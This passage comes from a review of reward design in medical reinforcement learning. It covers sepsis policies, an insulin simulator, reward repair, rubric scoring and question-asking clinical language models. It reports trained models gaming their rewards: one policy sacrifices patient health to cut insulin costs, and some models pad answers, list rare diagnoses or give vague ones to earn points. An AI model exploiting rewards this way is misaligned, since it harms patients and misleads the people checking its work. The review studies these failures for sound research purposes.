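Raghu and colleagues attributed the policy's behaviour in severe cases to the small number of such cases in the records. According to Riachi and colleagues, Gottesman and colleagues instead blamed the lack of untreated patients for comparison and the reward's penalty on high SOFA scores, which made aggressive treatment of severe cases look bad.

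Collecting more severe cases should help if they are merely rare. If doctors treat nearly all severe patients aggressively, though, the new records will also contain few examples of less aggressive treatment.

Gottesman and colleagues' account is more convincing, but the penalty on severity probably matters less than the missing patients. Under Raghu and colleagues' formula, a SOFA score that stays high for 72 hours subtracts only 0.45 points, compared with 30 for a death. Deaths must therefore be the main reason aggressive treatment looks bad in the records. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues also found a bias against aggressive treatment when they rewarded only the final outcome, so switching to a coarse reward would not remove it.

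A policy that exploits its reward would actually collect more reward if doctors followed it. The under-treating policy would probably collect less, because more patients in shock would die. The program has overestimated that policy's score. A designer can tell the two problems apart by counting how many recorded patients in a given state received the treatment the policy recommends. If almost none did, the high value is a guess about an untried treatment. If many did, and their treatment earned high rewards but they fared badly, the problem is in the reward.

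The same problem can arise when a program learns from a model of patients instead of directly from their records. Riachi and colleagues cite work in which such a model wrongly predicted that patients would be discharged under the learned policy. The model had been estimated from records that left out some influences on treatment. Keeping the policy closer to what doctors did makes sense for such faults, and Raghu and colleagues did this in 2018 with a similar reward.

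### Insulin doses in a simulator

Researchers can run a policy in a simulator and measure the harm it causes. The main medical test of reward hacking uses a type 1 diabetes simulator approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Every five minutes, the policy receives the previous four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses, then chooses the next dose. A full run has 5,760 steps, or 20 days.

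Laidlaw and colleagues took patient health as the true reward and trained programs on a reward for keeping treatment cheap. The table shows median health scores, in thousands, over five training runs. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Health score |
|---|---|
| Base policy | -72.6 |
| Trained on cost alone | -599.0 |
| Trained on cost, with doses close to the base policy's | -73.4 |
| Trained on cost, with glucose levels and doses both close to the base policy's | -47.6 |
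| Trained on health | -43.4 |

The policy trained on cost alone sacrifices the patient's health to keep spending low, and its health score is about eight times as bad as the base policy's. But the cost reward correlated with health under the base policy, so a designer who checked it against ordinary treatment would have found some support for using it.

Keeping the doses similar did not help, because small differences accumulate. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step resembles the base policy in every decision, but after many steps the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. This matters for sepsis too, where researchers often report how closely a policy agrees with doctors' doses. Laidlaw and colleagues got much better results by limiting how far the policy could change the overall pattern of states and doses. Their best version closed 86% of the gap between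 the base policy and the policy trained on health.

The method rests on a bound on the true reward. Both gains below are improvements over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of each reward under that policy, and r is the correlation between the two rewards:

true gain ≥ (written gain - √((1 - r²) × χ²)) / r

Here χ² measures how much the new policy's behaviour differs from the base policy's. Each combination of state and treatment has a ratio, which is how often it occurs under the new policy divided by how often it occurs under the base policy. χ² is the average of these ratios over the new policy's decisions, minus 1.

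In the vasopressor example, a policy that always gives the moderate dose has a χ² of 1/0.49 - 1, or 1.04, and a written gain of 0.94. The bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.23, and the actual gain is 0.89. For a policy that always gives the high dose, the written gain rises to 2.87, but χ² is 99, the bound falls to -8.0, and the actual gain is -5.7. A program that maximizes the bound would therefore reject the high dose without access to the true reward.

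The bound depends on the correlation r, which nobody can calculate without the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues tried several strengths for the limit on change and reported the one with the best health score, so their table shows what the method can achieve when someone already knows the right setting. If the base policy never gives a treatment that the new policy uses, χ² is infinite and there is no guarantee.

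Pan and colleagues, who introduced this benchmark, describe it with the roles reversed. Their program learned from a score of health risk and neglected cost. They too found that the true reward fell, without a sudden drop. A patient might not object to a program that ignores the price of her insulin, but a health service might, and nothing in the simulator determines which of the two rewards is the true one.

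### Repairing the reward with comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues try to correct the cost reward instead of limiting the policy. Their method, preference-based reward repair, first trains a policy on the written reward. It then runs this policy and a reference policy, and asks someone which of two resulting courses is better. From the answers it learns a correction:

repaired reward = written reward + correction

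It trains a new policy on the repaired reward and repeats the process.

The training procedure is based on the assumption that most of the written reward is right. When the written reward already ranks two courses of treatment correctly, the procedure keeps the correction for both close to zero. When the ranking is wrong, the procedure mainly lowers the reward of the worse course. If it mainly raised the reward of the better course, the program might learn to copy the reference policy's mistakes, since the reference policy usually wins the early comparisons.

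For glucose, the reference policy imitated a few demonstrations by a standard automatic insulin controller. The policy trained on the repaired reward was better for patients than the reference policy. In at least one round of comparisons, it also did significantly better than each of four competing methods, including one that learned the whole reward from comparisons. It did so even though the cost reward violates the method's assumption that a faulty reward is too high. The cost reward is too low for good treatment, because good treatment is expensive.

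When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on the repaired glucose reward for much longer than they had during the repair, the health results eventually got worse. They recommend training for about as long as during the repair. This is sensible, but the need for such a limit means that a policy can still exploit the repaired reward.

The comparisons are a larger obstacle in practice. Each round used 1,521 of them, and each compared two stretches of up to 1,920 steps, or nearly seven days of glucose readings. A computer, rather than doctors, generated the answers from the true health score, with some random error. The repaired policy is guaranteed to match or beat the reference policy once it stops changing, but only if the answers are error-free and judge each stretch by how far its decisions fell short of the best ones. Doctors who compare week-long records will make mistakes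 and may disagree about what they are looking for. In the tomato grid, doubling the noise in the answers made the results worse.

### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, don't ask anyone for feedback. They consider every reward that has a chosen correlation with the written one under the reference policy, and train the program to do as well as possible under the worst of them. With gains in standard deviations again, the program maximizes

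r × written gain - √(1 - r²) × √(χ² - (written gain)²)

For the moderate dose in the vasopressor example, this raises the guaranteed gain from 0.23 to 0.28. The guarantee improves because part of the change in behaviour produced the written gain, and the formula does not count that part as a risk.

Across four tasks, including the glucose task, the resulting policies scored higher under the worst plausible reward than those from Laidlaw and colleagues' method and stayed competitive on the true reward. The method therefore protects against the worst case more than it improves the patient's expected health.

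The protection depends on the chosen correlation. Liu, Sun and Zheng tried several values and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return. For glucose, that value was 0.9. Unlike Laidlaw and colleagues' method of choosing a setting, this one does not use the true reward, but it does not measure how well cost tracks health. If the real correlation is lower than the chosen value, the true reward lies outside the set of rewards considered in training, and the guarantee no longer applies.

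The method also needs a good estimate of how often each policy reaches each state, which a neural network provides by learning to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. In the glucose task, the network detected no new states for any policy compared with the reference policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng acknowledge that it may have missed rare ones, and an insulin program could do the most harm in a rare state such as dangerously low blood sugar.

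Both remedies, like Laidlaw and colleagues' method, require running each new policy in the simulator to see what happens to the patient. A program that learns only from sepsis records cannot do this. Its designer would have to use those records to estimate which states the policy leads to, but the records contain no untreated patients in severe shock.

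## Rewarding language models that ask questions before they treat

Most sepsis programs receive a patient's measurements at every step without asking for them. A language model advising on a new patient starts with a short complaint and must decide what to ask, when to stop asking and what to do. Its designer can reward only the final decision, or also the questions that led to it. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, compared the two approaches in simulators simple enough for them to calculate the best possible strategy.

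They built three tasks. In the first, a patient wants a refill of a blood pressure drug or an anti-inflammatory painkiller, and the model can approve, change or refuse the refill, or refer the case. In the second, a patient has acute chest or abdominal pain, and the model's choices range from routine evaluation to emergency treatment. In the third, the model picks one of three intensities of anticoagulant treatment, which prevents clots but can cause bleeding.

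Each simulated patient has a hidden condition, such as a moderate or high level of risk, and a list of findings that are either present or absent. There are 12 possible findings for refills, 18 for acute diagnosis and 6 for dosing. At each turn the model asks about one finding or commits to a treatment, which ends the case. The reward is

r = value of the treatment for the hidden condition - 0.03 × number of questions

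One test patient has abdominal pain and needs emergency treatment. The best strategy asks about four findings and then gives that treatment, for a reward of 0.95 - 0.12 = 0.83. A model that asks one question and admits the patient without emergency treatment gets 0.20 - 0.03 = 0.17.

Murphy and Saenz could work out the best strategy because they had set the probability of every finding themselves. That strategy asks a question only if the expected improvement in treatment is greater than the penalty for asking. They also chose the treatment values by hand, and no clinician has validated those values, so the results are about learning and not about patient care.

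### Learning from groups of attempts

Murphy and Saenz trained MedGemma-4B, a medical language model with 4 billion parameters. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method for language models. The model produced eight dialogues for each patient, and training made its words in the better-than-average dialogues more likely and its words in the others less likely.

Suppose seven attempts at the abdominal case score 0.17 and one scores 0.83. The average is 0.25, so the successful dialogue scores 0.58 above it and the others 0.08 below. Training then makes all four questions in the successful dialogue more likely, even if one of them contributed nothing. If all eight attempts score 0.17, the model learns nothing from this patient.

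The second version of the reward adds credit for information. After each answer, the simulator updates the probability of every hidden condition and calculates the remaining uncertainty:

H = -(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

The credit for a question is λ × (H before the answer − H after it), where H is the entropy over the possible conditions and λ sets how much information is worth. With natural logarithms, H is 0.69 when two conditions are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. Repeating a question earns no credit. Murphy and Saenz used the credit only in training and evaluated every model on the original reward.

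### Results in acute diagnosis

The best strategy asks 3.9 questions on average. The table shows how the trained models did on 60 new patients. The third column adds back the penalty for asking questions, so it measures only the value of the treatments.

| Training | Overall value | Value of treatments alone | Questions per patient | Value for high-risk patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.33 | 2.5 | 0.160 |
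| Outcome only | 0.285 ± 0.027 | 0.34 | 1.8 | 0.098 |
| Outcome and information credit (λ = 0.2) | 0.313 ± 0.024 | 0.38 | 2.1 | 0.157 |
| Separate asking and treating, step 40 | 0.329 | 0.46 | 4.4 | 0.248 |
| Separate asking and treating, final | 0.304 | 0.45 | 5.0 | 0.158 |

Outcome-only training raised the overall value by 0.034, but about 0.02 of that came from asking fewer questions, and the treatments hardly improved. Training with information credit did improve the treatments, although the model still asked about half as many questions as the best strategy.

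The difference between the two methods is uncertain. Each of these two rows averages three training runs, and the runs' scores overlap. The gap of 0.028 is about 1.3 times its standard error. The result in the last column is even less certain because only two of the 60 patients were high-risk, and Murphy and Saenz call it illustrative.

They put more weight on the 35 moderate-risk patients. For each one they sampled 12 dialogues and checked whether at least one came within 0.03 of the best strategy's reward. The share of patients who passed rose from 38% with outcome-only training to 67% with information credit. This is a weak test of reliability, because one success in 12 is enough to pass. If every patient were equally difficult, about 9% of single dialogues would have succeeded with information credit, compared with 4% with outcome-only training.

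Murphy and Saenz describe the short dialogues as shortcuts that exploit the reward. I would call them a learning failure, because the strategy that earns the most under the same reward asks more than twice as many questions. Dropping a question always avoids a 0.03-point penalty. A third or fourth question helps only if the model draws the right conclusion from the answers, and emergency treatment in this task requires several supporting findings. So the model probably finds the small, certain gain from dropping questions long before it finds the larger gain from asking them.

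The last two rows come from a method that trains asking and treating separately. In the first phase, the model gathers findings and may not treat. In the second, it chooses a treatment based on what it found. Its treatments were the best of all, but it asked low-risk patients too many questions. The results at step 40 are also biased in the method's favor, because Murphy and Saenz chose that step by looking at the test patients. Both rows come from a single run.

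### How much is a question worth?

In the dosing task, a useful question reduces uncertainty by about 0.33. That is roughly the difference between two equally likely conditions and odds of 88 to 12. The credit covers the cost of the question when

λ × 0.33 > 0.03

which gives a λ of about 0.09 or more. Murphy and Saenz therefore expected 0.1 to work, and tried smaller and larger values as well. The best strategy here asks about 2.8 questions.

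| λ | Overall value | Value of treatments alone | Questions per patient | Dialogues with one question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | -0.022 | 0.061 | 2.76 | 74% |
| 0 (outcome only) | -0.012 | 0.030 | 1.40 | 91% |
| 0.03 | -0.010 | 0.027 | 1.24 | 93% |
| 0.1 | -0.036 | 0.044 | 2.67 | 62% |
| 0.2 | -0.091 | 0.032 | 4.10 | 31% |

With a weight of 0.03, a useful question earns 0.01 but carries a penalty of 0.03, so the model still avoids asking it. With a weight of 0.2, the question earns 0.066, more than twice the penalty, and the model asks too many questions. With a weight of 0.1, the average is close to that of the best strategy.

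However, the average is misleading. With λ at 0.1, 62% of the dialogues contained a single question, so the other 38% must have averaged more than five, in a task with only six findings. The same calculation gives more than five for λ = 0 and λ = 0.2. The credit seems to have changed how often the model asked about nearly every finding, but the model does not seem to have learned when to stop.

The setting of 0.1 lowered the overall value below that of the untrained model. Murphy and Saenz point out that there was little to gain, as the best strategy beats the best fixed dose by only 0.075. But the third column suggests that every trained model also chose worse treatments than the untrained one. Outcome-only training and the smallest credit achieved higher overall values than the untrained model only because the models asked fewer questions. These are single training runs, so the small differences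 may be noise.

Results for subgroups also need careful interpretation. The test included only six patients at high risk of a clot, and they did best at λ = 0.03, where the model asked the fewest questions. Murphy and Saenz attribute such results to a tendency to treat aggressively on little information, which suits patients who need strong treatment but endangers those who bleed easily.

### What the credits add up to

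Suppose the model asks three questions, and its uncertainty goes from H₀ to H₁, H₂ and H₃. The credits are

λ(H₀ - H₁) + λ(H₁ - H₂) + λ(H₂ - H₃) = λ(H₀ - H₃)

The intermediate values cancel, leaving the starting uncertainty minus the final uncertainty. All attempts on the same patient start from the same uncertainty, so the model in effect earns reward for how certain it is when it stops.

This is potential-based shaping with -λH as the score of a state, except that the final score is not zero, so the best policy is no longer guaranteed to stay the same. For example, a question might reduce uncertainty by 0.2 but have no way to affect the treatment. The original reward subtracts 0.03 for asking it, so the best policy skips it. With λ at 0.2, the question also earns a bonus of 0.04, for a net gain of 0.01, so the best policy asks it.

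Setting the final score to zero would restore the guarantee but remove any effect of the credit. GRPO as Murphy and Saenz use it gives each dialogue one total score and applies it to every word the model wrote. If the credits added up to the same number in all eight dialogues, the dialogues would compare just as they would without credits.

The paper presents its credit as dense, but the model never learns which question earned it. The credit is in effect a second final reward, for certainty, added to the one for treatment. It can still help by separating dialogues that would otherwise tie. Two dialogues with three questions each and the same treatment have equal outcome rewards, but the credit ranks the one with more informative questions higher. It also pushes a model that asks too few questions towards asking more, which is useful as long as this bias roughly offsets the model's tendency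 to ask too few.

Rewarding certainty is an imperfect goal in medicine because the reward doesn't depend on how serious the possible conditions are. If an emergency has a probability of 3%, the uncertainty about it is only 0.13, and a model that removes all of it earns 0.027 points at λ = 0.2. Settling an even split between two mild conditions earns 0.139, five times as much. This may be one reason the models trained with credit asked high-risk patients only 1.1 to 1.5 questions on average. Murphy and Saenz suggest rewarding a question for its chance of changing the best treatment, which would address the problem more directly.

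### Starting from good examples

Developers usually train a model on example dialogues before they use reinforcement learning. For the refill task, Murphy and Saenz first trained the model on 800 examples, after which it asked 2.8 questions on average and had a value of 0.195 for high-risk patients. Outcome-only training then raised the overall value from 0.318 to 0.431 but lowered the value for the seven high-risk patients to 0.032. With information credit, the value for these patients was only slightly higher, at 0.043.

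They also tested whether reinforcement learning could make up for missing training examples. When the diagnosis examples contained no high-risk patients, the model never chose emergency treatment, so there was no success to reinforce. When they kept 30% of the high-risk examples, the model chose emergency treatment in 21% of its dialogues. Information credit then raised the value for the 14 high-risk test patients from -0.285 to 0.092, and the model made fewer very bad decisions. But it also made almost no excellent ones, as the share of these patients with at least one near-best dialogue in 12 fell from 100% to 14%. The overall value dropped from 0.337 to 0.236. Adding the missing examples looks like a better solution.

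### Outcome rewards that models exploited

In medicine, several clear examples of models exploiting rewards involve outcome rewards, although the usual warning is about frequent rewards, like those the program exploited in the boat race. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeats this warning for language models, describing process rewards, which are given for steps in the reasoning, as "easier to hack if mis-specified" than rewards for the final answer.

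In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 959 pathology cases. The model lists up to ten possible diagnoses and requests further tests, and a larger language model checks whether the right diagnosis is on the list. Hua and colleagues found two ways models gained points without diagnosing better. Some added rare diseases to the list for every case, because a few training cases had rare diseases. Others gave diagnoses so vague that they matched many diseases, and the checker accepted them.

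To discourage long lists, the reward depends on the position i of the right diagnosis among n candidates:

R = e^(-i/τ) / (e^(-1/τ) + e^(-2/τ) + … + e^(-n/τ))

Hua and colleagues set τ = 0.8 for the first list. At that value, a correct diagnosis ranked first earns 0.73 in a list of three and 0.71 in a list of ten, but one ranked second in a list of three earns only 0.21. The formula therefore strongly rewards putting the most likely disease first but barely penalizes adding seven more. Consistent with this, the lists averaged 9.6 diagnoses with a simple reward of 1 for including the correct one, and still averaged 7.4 with the new reward. Accuracy of the final diagnosis, made after further test results, rose from 31.4% to 38.2%.

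A separate penalty of 0.3 applies when a diagnosis contradicts the facts, such as testicular cancer in a patient with ovarian cancer. It also applies when one matches most of the wrong alternatives discussed in the original case report, which is a clever test for vagueness, but only 384 of the training cases listed such alternatives. In their experiment on the reward, Hua and colleagues compared formulas for the list and did not test the penalty separately.

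*Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) describes a cruder form of this problem in medical question answering, where models skipped the reasoning and gave an answer directly. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical language model, found that rewarding a whole interview led the model to ask redundant questions, which helped it cover more of the expected facts. Murphy and Saenz found the opposite, although both studies gave one reward per dialogue. The results probably differ because the studies penalized questions differently.

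Penalizing a model for each question is harder outside a simulator. Murphy and Saenz's model can request only one finding per turn, in a fixed format. In free text, a model can ask several questions in one turn, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) found that this was one of the ways models learned to exploit the reward in both single-turn and multi-turn training. A designer would have to count questions rather than turns.

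### Adding up points for good steps

Many developers now score medical answers with a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer should contain. A second language model checks each item, and the reward is the weighted sum of the results. The reward has fine-grained components, but the model being trained receives it only once, at the end of its answer.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this on medical consultations with a 4-billion-parameter model. Training raised the answers' rubric coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but their score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate physician-written criteria for whether an answer gets the main decision right. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

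The reward is flawed partly because it adds up the scores for separate rubric items. Suppose a rubric has three items of equal weight: sending the patient to an emergency department, recommending fluids, and rechecking the temperature. An answer that omits only the emergency referral still gets two thirds of the points. The researchers measured this effect by editing the untrained model's answers. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

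They then grouped the items and gave points for a group only if the answer satisfied every item in it, so the incomplete answer in the example would get nothing. Grouping the items without rewording them raised the physicians' score from 26.0 to 34.9, while training the model to write shorter answers raised it only to 27.1. A version with rewritten groups and explicit reasons for failure reached 36.8. All of these scores are well below the untrained model's 54.1, so the way points were added up explains roughly a third of the drop in score after training.

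In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the rest to the contents of the rubrics. In the rubrics they analysed, 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should include and 8.6% to errors it should avoid. They also separated this problem from mistakes by the checker. With a weak checker, the share of newly earned medical points that three stronger models unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong checker, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Even with the strong checker, judges who saw the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges who didn't see the rubric preferred the untrained model on 78.4%.

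Both explanations can be true, since a model can collect easy points instead of the important one and also fill an answer with errors that no item penalizes. *ConRub-Med* (2026) partly addresses the second problem by subtracting points for incorrect content. Its training rewards were lower than with yes-or-no scoring, but its average on medical tests was higher, 51.5 compared with 49.3.

Scores for individual reasoning steps also have to be combined into one reward. In *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical exam questions and used a second model to rate each step from 0 to 1. When the reward was the average rating, the reward rose to nearly 1.0, but accuracy ended 0.9 points below that of the untrained model. Using the lowest rating instead raised accuracy by 8.5 points.

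Three steps rated 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 have an average of 0.67. If the model adds six harmless steps rated 0.95, the average rises to 0.86, although the bad step is still there. The minimum stays at 0.2 until the model fixes that step.

Fan and colleagues compared this with a reward that ignores the steps and checks only whether an answer agrees with the majority of the model's own attempts. This reward also made the model more consistent but not much more accurate. When a question has four or five options, different mistakes often lead to the same wrong answer, which training then reinforces.

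### Comparing questions asked at the same moment

Murphy and Saenz's method cannot tell a model which of its questions was useful. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *PCQC*, do this by comparing alternatives. At a given point in a dialogue the model proposes four questions. A simulated patient, who has the full case record, answers all four, and a separate language model estimates the probability of the correct diagnosis after each answer. The credit for a question is

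credit = (its probability - average of the four) / standard deviation of the four

If the probabilities are 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.7, the credits are about -0.9, -0.3, -0.3 and +1.4. The dialogue continues with only one of the questions, but the model learns from all four. Because the credits at each point add up to zero, the model cannot increase its total credit simply by asking more questions. The credits teach it which question to ask, and the reward for a correct diagnosis teaches it everything else.

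Averaged over four sets of test cases, the results were as follows.

| Training | Correct diagnoses | Questions per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Example dialogues only | 49.5% | 1.46 |
| Plus outcome reward | 58.7% | 2.25 |
| Plus outcome reward and question credit | 63.1% | 1.51 |

Outcome-only training made Li and colleagues' model ask more questions, whereas Murphy and Saenz's asked fewer. Li and colleagues did not penalize questions, so asking fewer did not increase their model's reward. Rewarding only outcomes does not by itself make a model stop asking early.

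The comparison is fairly convincing because each method was trained three times, and the methods used similar amounts of computing in the one test where this was reported. On one of the four test sets, there was practically no gain in accuracy (61.8% compared with 61.6%). Li and colleagues also checked whether better questions receive more credit. They had the trained model finish 128 cases several times from each of four opening questions. It reached the right diagnosis in 65.1% of dialogues that began with the highest-rated question, and in 60.9% of those that began with one of the four chosen at random.

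The method needs a complete record for every training patient and a list of possible answers. Exam cases provide both, but hospitals often don't. Like the uncertainty credit, the method gives too little reward for a question that rules out an unlikely but dangerous disease, because ruling it out hardly changes the probability of the correct diagnosis.

Other researchers also reward information or steps. *FaithMed* (2026) scores steps such as finding and appraising evidence, and compares each step with others the model took in a similar situation. *ProMed* (2025) scores a question by the clinical facts it reveals, and warns that spreading a reward over every word can favour longer questions, because more words receive it.

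### Should the process count?

Murphy and Saenz argue that two models can choose the same treatment and still differ in reliability, because one gathered the evidence and the other guessed. An outcome reward can't distinguish the two models in a single case, but it can over many cases, because some of the guesses will be wrong. In Murphy and Saenz's own simulators, the strategy with the highest outcome reward also gathers the right evidence.

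The main argument for rewarding the process is that it helps a model learn from limited cases. When one patient in 30 has an emergency, a model that guesses may go through much of its training before guessing lowers its reward. A doctor who has to check the model's advice also needs to see the evidence behind it, and a reward for the treatment alone gives the model no credit for providing it.

The main argument against rewarding individual steps is that someone has to judge them. *C-MIG* (2026) notes that a stronger teacher model's knowledge limits the rewards it can give. According to *MedPRMBench* (2026), earlier tests of models that judge reasoning steps were mostly mathematical and did not cover medical failures such as a missed safety check. A designer can avoid open-ended judgement by rewarding similarity to a reference, as *Dr. Assistant* (2026) does for both reasoning and questions,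 but good reasoning or a good question may then lose points for differing from the reference. In one of Murphy and Saenz's examples, a model reached the correct emergency treatment with four requests that differed from those of the best strategy.

The evidence so far doesn't favor either kind of reward in general. Models exploited outcome rewards when the checker accepted vague or padded answers, and they exploited detailed rewards when easy points could make up for a serious omission. Whether the model can raise its reward without helping the patient seems to matter more than how often the reward arrives. The uncertainty credit was fairly safe in this respect because its total is capped at 0.2 × log 3, or 0.22 points, when there are three possible conditions. The simulator also calculates it from the findings, so persuasive wording has no effect.

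A designer can also make the process reward conditional on the outcome. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a method for programming tasks that rewards good reasoning only if the finished program is correct. In medicine, this would stop a model from earning points for a thorough work-up that ends in the wrong treatment. But a model that nearly always mistreats a rare emergency would then get almost no credit for asking the right questions about it, even though outcome rewards already provide the least guidance in such cases.

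## Comparing policies trained on different rewards

Suppose a team trains one sepsis policy on survival alone and another on survival plus points for falling lactate. To compare the two with a single number, the team has to score both on some reward, and that choice can decide the winner. Here is an invented example with a final reward of ±15:

| | Trained on survival | Trained on survival and lactate |
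|---|---|---|
| Patients who survive | 88% | 85% |
| Average lactate points | 2 | 4 |
| Score on survival alone | 11.4 | 10.5 |
| Score on survival plus lactate | 13.4 | 14.5 |

Each policy scores higher than the other on the reward it was trained on. Training is supposed to produce this, so neither result is good evidence that one policy is better. The team could score both policies on a third reward that neither was trained on. This would remove the advantage of being scored on the training reward, but someone would still have to choose the third reward's weights.

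### Four kinds of reward in medR

In the medR study, Xu and colleagues trained policies on a final-outcome reward, an intermediate reward, a composite of the two, and their own reward, which adds up changes in a health score and subtracts a penalty for the dose. Within each of the three tasks, they used the same patients and learning method for every reward. The sepsis task used 7,501 patients from MIMIC-IV and 25 dose combinations. The ventilation task used 2,168 patients from eICU and 18 combinations of settings. The dialysis task used 857 patients from Amsterdam and allowed any dose from 0 to 60 mL per kilogram per hour.

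The final-outcome reward was +100 if the patient survived to discharge from intensive care and −100 if not. The intermediate reward used the SOFA score for sepsis and an estimate of kidney filtration for dialysis. For ventilation, Xu and colleagues considered a published reward based on ventilator-free days, but it gave points too rarely in their patients to train a policy. They instead used the intermediate part of a published composite reward.

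The table shows estimates from weighted importance sampling, with 95% intervals. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | -54.5 (-55.5 to -53.5) | -56.9 (-57.3 to -56.6) | -87.6 (-92.5 to -82.8) |
| Final outcome only | -45.3 (-46.5 to -44.0) | -31.1 (-32.9 to -29.2) | -35.0 (-51.3 to -17.4) |
| Intermediate only | -13.1 (-14.0 to -12.2) | -25.0 (-26.5 to -23.6) | -39.0 (-51.8 to -26.1) |
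| Composite | -17.7 (-18.9 to -16.6) | -24.3 (-25.6 to -23.2) | -35.6 (-51.8 to -19.9) |
| medR, written by GPT-4 | -12.4 (-13.1 to -11.6) | -19.0 (-20.8 to -17.1) | -34.7 (-52.7 to -16.5) |

In sepsis, the policy trained on survival scores only slightly better than the clinicians, and the policies trained on the other three rewards score much higher. medR scores best, but its interval overlaps with that of the plain SOFA reward, which achieves nearly all of the same gain over the survival reward. In dialysis, the four intervals overlap almost completely. When a smaller language model wrote the medR reward for dialysis, the policy scored -39.5, lower than the policies trained on the three standard rewards.

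Xu and colleagues computed these scores with a reward that none of the policies had trained on, written by another language model, DeepSeek-R1. This is a sensible precaution, because a policy has an advantage when scored on the reward it trained on. But if DeepSeek-R1 worked from the same instructions as the models that wrote the medR rewards, its reward probably resembles theirs and could still favor the policies trained on the medR rewards.

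The resemblance could matter a lot because dose penalties can outweigh changes in health. The instructions call for a health score built from measures between 0 and 1 and a dose penalty at every step. In a sample sepsis reward that Xu and colleagues print, the penalty reaches 0.5 points per hour, so middling doses of both drugs for 72 hours would subtract up to 18 points. Changes in the health score mostly cancel over a stay, so even going from the worst possible state to perfect health would add only about 1 point. Under a scoring reward like that, a return of -54.5 would consist almost entirely of dose penalties, and the ranking would mainly show which policy gives the lowest doses. Xu and colleagues do report that the policies trained on standard rewards tended to give higher doses than medR's, but this doesn't show whether the lower doses were good for patients.

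The headline result, a score 77% higher than the clinicians', has no fixed meaning either, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 100 points to every return would change the 77% to 93% without changing the ranking.

Xu and colleagues leave survival out of the reward, which a program learns from, because they argue that mortality belongs in fitness, an outside measure of whether the program learned the right thing. That's reasonable, but it implies that the finished policies should be tested on mortality. Xu and colleagues used a measure that includes survival to choose among candidate rewards, then ranked the policies on DeepSeek-R1's reward. Scoring the policies on survival alone, as in the pruning experiments, would show whether the policy trained on survival really is the worst at keeping patients alive.

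Another measure, which can be calculated without a reward, is how often each policy chose the same treatment as the doctors of patients who survived. In sepsis, the figures were 25.4% for the final-outcome reward, 27.5% for the intermediate and composite rewards, and 27.7% for medR, so the last three are roughly tied. Survivors tend to be less ill and to receive lower doses, so a policy that gives low doses may match their doctors more often without being better for other patients.

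### Do composite rewards keep patients stable but no better?

Xu and colleagues conclude that a policy trained on a composite reward learns to collect bonuses by keeping the patient in a "safe but non-improving state". If they are right, this would be a clinical case of reward hacking.

Most of the evidence comes from the three correlations that Xu and colleagues used to choose among candidate rewards. The composite rewards often did best on the correlation with good outcomes and very badly on the one with improvement at low doses. But these correlations were calculated on recorded courses of treatment, which doctors had directed. They show that composite rewards give high totals to some patients who improved little for the doses they received. A policy could exploit that, but the correlations do not show a policy doing so. The measure of improvement also subtracts points for doses, as medR's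 own reward does, which gives medR a built-in advantage.

The second piece of evidence is the composite policies' scores, which Xu and colleagues describe as low for ventilation and dialysis. But in dialysis the composite policy ranked third of the eight trained policies, less than one point behind the best, and in ventilation it did slightly better than the policy trained on the intermediate reward alone. The worry is plausible, since any reward for being stable creates this incentive, but the medR results are weak evidence that it has happened.

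### Scoring each policy on several rewards

A team can score its policies on more than one reward. Roggeveen and colleagues scored each of their ventilator policies on six rewards, which differ in a weighting factor of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 or 8. This factor sets the balance between the final reward and an intermediate reward, which covers changes in how much oxygen reaches the blood for a given supply and in how much of each breath fails to remove carbon dioxide. They trained policies at each setting and then scored them at the other five, a procedure they call cross off-policy evaluation.

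They trained 69,120 models and derived two policies from each, one that always chose the setting with the highest estimated value and one that could move the pressure and the oxygen concentration by at most one level from the current setting. Of these 138,240 policies, 17,182 did well on the first scoring, but only 9,635 of those, or 56%, still did well under the other weightings. The success of the other 44% depended on the weights, which a researcher who scored the policies only once would have missed.

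For medR, the same procedure would mean scoring each of the four policies on all four training rewards. If a policy ranked near the top on all four, its high rank would not depend on which reward was used for scoring.

But the six rewards in the ventilator study all have the same components. In the ARDS Network's trial, larger breaths improved blood oxygen at first but did not save lives. All six rewards would wrongly credit such a treatment, in different amounts. Roggeveen and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires each component to be desirable by itself.

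Luck is another problem. Roggeveen and colleagues tested their policies on 30% of 1,118 admissions, or about 335. Among 138,240 candidates, some will score well only because they happen to agree with the doctors of patients who recovered. Those patients raise the scores of these policies under every weighting, so cross-scoring removes little of the luck, and testing on new patients would remove more.

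One model that passed every scoring and ranked in the top tenth gave an unusually low value to one combination of high pressure and high oxygen. Roggeveen and colleagues noticed this only when they plotted the model's values for each setting, and they say it could disqualify the model from clinical use.

### OVISS and the timing of vasopressin

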